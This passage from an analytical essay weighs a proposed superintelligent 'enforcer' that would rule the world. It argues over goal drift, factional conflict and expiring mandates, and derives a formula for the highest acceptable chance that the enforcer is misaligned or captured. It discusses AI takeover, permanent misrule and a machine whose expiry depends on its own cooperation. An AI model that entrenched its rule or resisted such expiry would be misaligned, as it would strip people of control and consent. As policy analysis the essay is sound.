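The first is that concepts become ambiguous as society changes. Tivy says that Americans had a clear idea of liberty in the 18th century, but the success of liberty changed their society so much that the idea is now ambiguous. A superintelligence would transform the world much faster, and its instructions would soon refer to circumstances that no longer existed. For instance, an order to protect "persons" might become hard to interpret if people began to merge with machines.

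The second reason is internal conflict. Any large system divides its work among parts, and the parts compete for resources even if they share the same ultimate values. Tivy's example is data centres in the western and eastern United States that end up in armed conflict. Governments can often unite their factions against a foreign enemy, but a world government would have no foreign enemy, so each part would try to gain power over the others.

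His third reason is mathematical. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An AI building a smarter successor would face a related obstacle, because it could not prove in general that everything its successor proved by the same rules was true. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, spent many years looking for AI designs that would provably keep their goals. Tivy regards that research as a failure and thinks such designs may be impossible.

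These reasons differ in strength. Gödel's theorem limits what a system can prove about itself, but a system can behave reliably without such a proof, as aircraft software does. The institute's lack of success shows that the problem is hard, but is only weak evidence that it has no solution. Tivy's evidence about factions comes from minds and governments whose members cannot copy themselves or inspect one another's reasoning, and he acknowledges that researchers hoped machines could use these abilities to cooperate. The argument from changing concepts is harder to answer, because a system that copied its instructions perfectly would also preserve outdated ones.

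Tivy's argument that no regime can last forever also does not rule out a tyranny that lasts 500 years, which would be bad enough for the people living under it. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse have not shown that such a regime is likely, and nobody has experience of a government run by AI.

If Tivy is right, the enforcer fails as a permanent solution, because it might begin with good goals and lose them, or break into factions with far more powerful weapons than any state has today. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, the enforcer could protect or oppress people for a very long time, depending on whether its goals are good. Supporters of the proposal need a machine that is stable enough to keep protecting people, but that stability would also make a mistake permanent.

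### Arrangements that expire

To guard against permanence, MacAskill proposes making major new laws and institutions explicitly temporary. Each would lapse after a set time, perhaps 20 years, unless people voted to renew it. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years. The permanent agreements took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill thinks this approach could suit any project to build highly capable AI, although he warns that many of his suggestions may be mistaken.

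Torres suggests that a machine's term could also end after a certain amount of computation. He describes a scenario in which a superintelligence processes information millions of times faster than a human brain. At a million times human speed, it would do the equivalent of 20 million years of thinking between two votes held 20 years apart. A limit on computation would bring the next vote forward, though voters might then have only minutes to consider what the machine had done.

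Renewal votes would address Jefferson's objection by giving each generation a vote. Unlike in Goertzel's plan for a handover, the machine's authority would end by default. But the expiry, like his handover, would depend on the machine's cooperation. People would need some power over the machine comparable to the Intelsat countries' ability to leave the negotiations.

Even if the votes work as planned, a frightened or careless public could let a good enforcer lapse and leave the world without protection. If each renewal had a 95 per cent chance of passing, a good enforcer would have only a 77 per cent chance of being renewed five times in a row. Voters would need another form of protection to fall back on, which means keeping the human institutions that the enforcer was supposed to replace.

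### When would the gamble be worth taking?

A defender can accept that the enforcer would lack consent and might last too long, and still argue that the risk is worth taking. Whether it is depends on five quantities:

- *v* is the chance of devastation without an enforcer, say over the next century.
- *L* is the cost of that devastation.
- *r* is the share of the risk that a good enforcer would remove.
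- *m* is the chance that the enforcer is misaligned or that someone captures it.
- *M* is the cost if that happens.

Without an enforcer, the expected cost is *vL*. With one, there is a chance *m* of suffering the cost *M*, and otherwise a good enforcer leaves part of the original danger in place. Building it is better only if

*vL* > *mM* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*)*vL*.

Solving for *m* gives the highest acceptable chance of a bad enforcer:

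*m* < *rvL* / (*M* − (1 − *r*)*vL*).

Suppose the chance of devastation is 20 per cent, an enforcer would remove 90 per cent of that risk, and a bad enforcer would do five times as much harm as devastation. Then *v* is 0.2, *r* is 0.9, *L* is 1 and *M* is 5, so *m* must be below 0.18 / 4.98, or about 3.6 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and the next table shows how much the answer depends on them.

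| Chance of devastation without an enforcer | Highest acceptable *m* if *M* = 1 | If *M* = 5 | If *M* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 0.36% | 0.09% |
| 20% | 18% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 47% | 9.1% | 2.3% |

*M* may well exceed *L*, because devastation as Bostrom defines it could be temporary. The Black Death killed far more than 15 per cent of Europe's people, and Europe recovered over the following generations. The survivors of a modern catastrophe could also rebuild and learn from it. Under a bad ruler that nobody could remove, each new generation would suffer the same misrule, and people might never be able to correct the mistake. *M* might be smaller if Tivy is right that such a ruler would eventually collapse, unless the ruler's collapse were itself a catastrophe.

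A stronger enforcer hardly changes the result. If it removed all the risk instead of 90 per cent, the limit on *m* would rise only from 3.6 to 4 per cent. Extra intelligence could easily add more risk than it removed if it made the machine harder to understand.

The formula favours the enforcer in one respect, since it counts no harm from living under a good one. If being constantly watched by an unaccountable but benevolent ruler were 5 per cent as bad as devastation, the highest acceptable *m* would fall to 2.6 per cent. If it were more than 18 per cent as bad, building the enforcer would be a mistake even if it were certain to be friendly. People who share Pettit's view of freedom might rate the harm that high, while people who care mainly about physical safety might rate it close to zero.

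The formula also compares the enforcer with doing nothing. If targeted measures could halve the danger, there would be less danger for the enforcer to remove, and *m* would have to be below about 1.6 per cent.

Waiting is another alternative. A 20 per cent risk spread evenly over a century is about 2.2 per cent in the first ten years. In the original example, delaying the enforcer by a decade for more safety research would be worthwhile if it reduced *m* by more than about 0.4 percentage points. This low threshold supports Torres's call to work on the control problem, and is a strong argument against rushing to install a machine before anyone has solved it. MacAskill similarly wants to slow the most rapid phase of AI progress so that people have more time to react, though he acknowledges that a country which slowed down alone might fall behind a rival.

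Nobody knows how to measure *m*. If builders could run 82 independent trials in which a machine ruled a world, and none went wrong, they could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 3.6 per cent. But they have only one world and, as with Goertzel's Nanny, could test the machine only before it took power. The public would have to judge claims of a very small *m* from theory and limited trials, possibly presented by the people who wanted to build the machine.

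### If the danger is extinction

Extinction would leave no survivors to rebuild, so *L* would be much larger. If extinction and a bad enforcer were equally bad, the limit on *m* would rise from 3.6 to about 18 per cent. If the bad enforcer let humanity survive in a condition half as bad as extinction, the limit would be 37.5 per cent. If its rule were twice as bad as extinction, because it involved endless suffering, the limit would be about 9 per cent.

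Which comparison is right depends partly on why extinction is bad. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it causes. On a further-loss view, the absence of everyone who might have lived afterwards is an additional loss, perhaps a far greater one. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that the difference between losing 99 and 100 per cent of humanity is much greater than the difference between peace and losing 99 per cent.

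A further-loss view makes *L* enormous, but it can make *M* enormous too, since a permanent bad ruler might ruin the same long future. *L* and *M* could then be nearly equal, or the enforcer could look more attractive if life under it would still be worth living.

On Torres's equivalence view, extinction would harm the one generation it killed, while a cruel ruler could make many generations suffer. If each generation under that ruler suffered a tenth of the harm of being killed, 100 generations would suffer ten times the harm of extinction. The highest acceptable *m* would then be about 1.8 per cent, lower than in the original example. Torres's current ethics could therefore make the supersingleton harder to justify, even as protection against the worst possible danger.

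Considering extinction instead of devastation also lowers *v*, because a weapon that kills 15 per cent of humanity is easier to imagine than one that kills everyone. If the chance of extinction without an enforcer were 2 per cent instead of 20, and a bad enforcer were exactly as bad as extinction, *m* would have to be below 1.8 per cent. The greater harm of extinction does not help the argument much if extinction is correspondingly less likely.

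Misaligned superintelligence is itself one of the main extinction risks that researchers discuss. Torres cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly one in ten chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a century, and Yudkowsky's estimate of a more than 95 per cent chance of annihilation. Torres doubts such predictions, which rest on judgement rather than measurement. But Ord's figure includes the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence in that time, so if he is right, the risk from building one would be higher than one in ten. That is well above the 3.6 per cent limit in the original example, and at best slightly below the 18 per cent limit for extinction.
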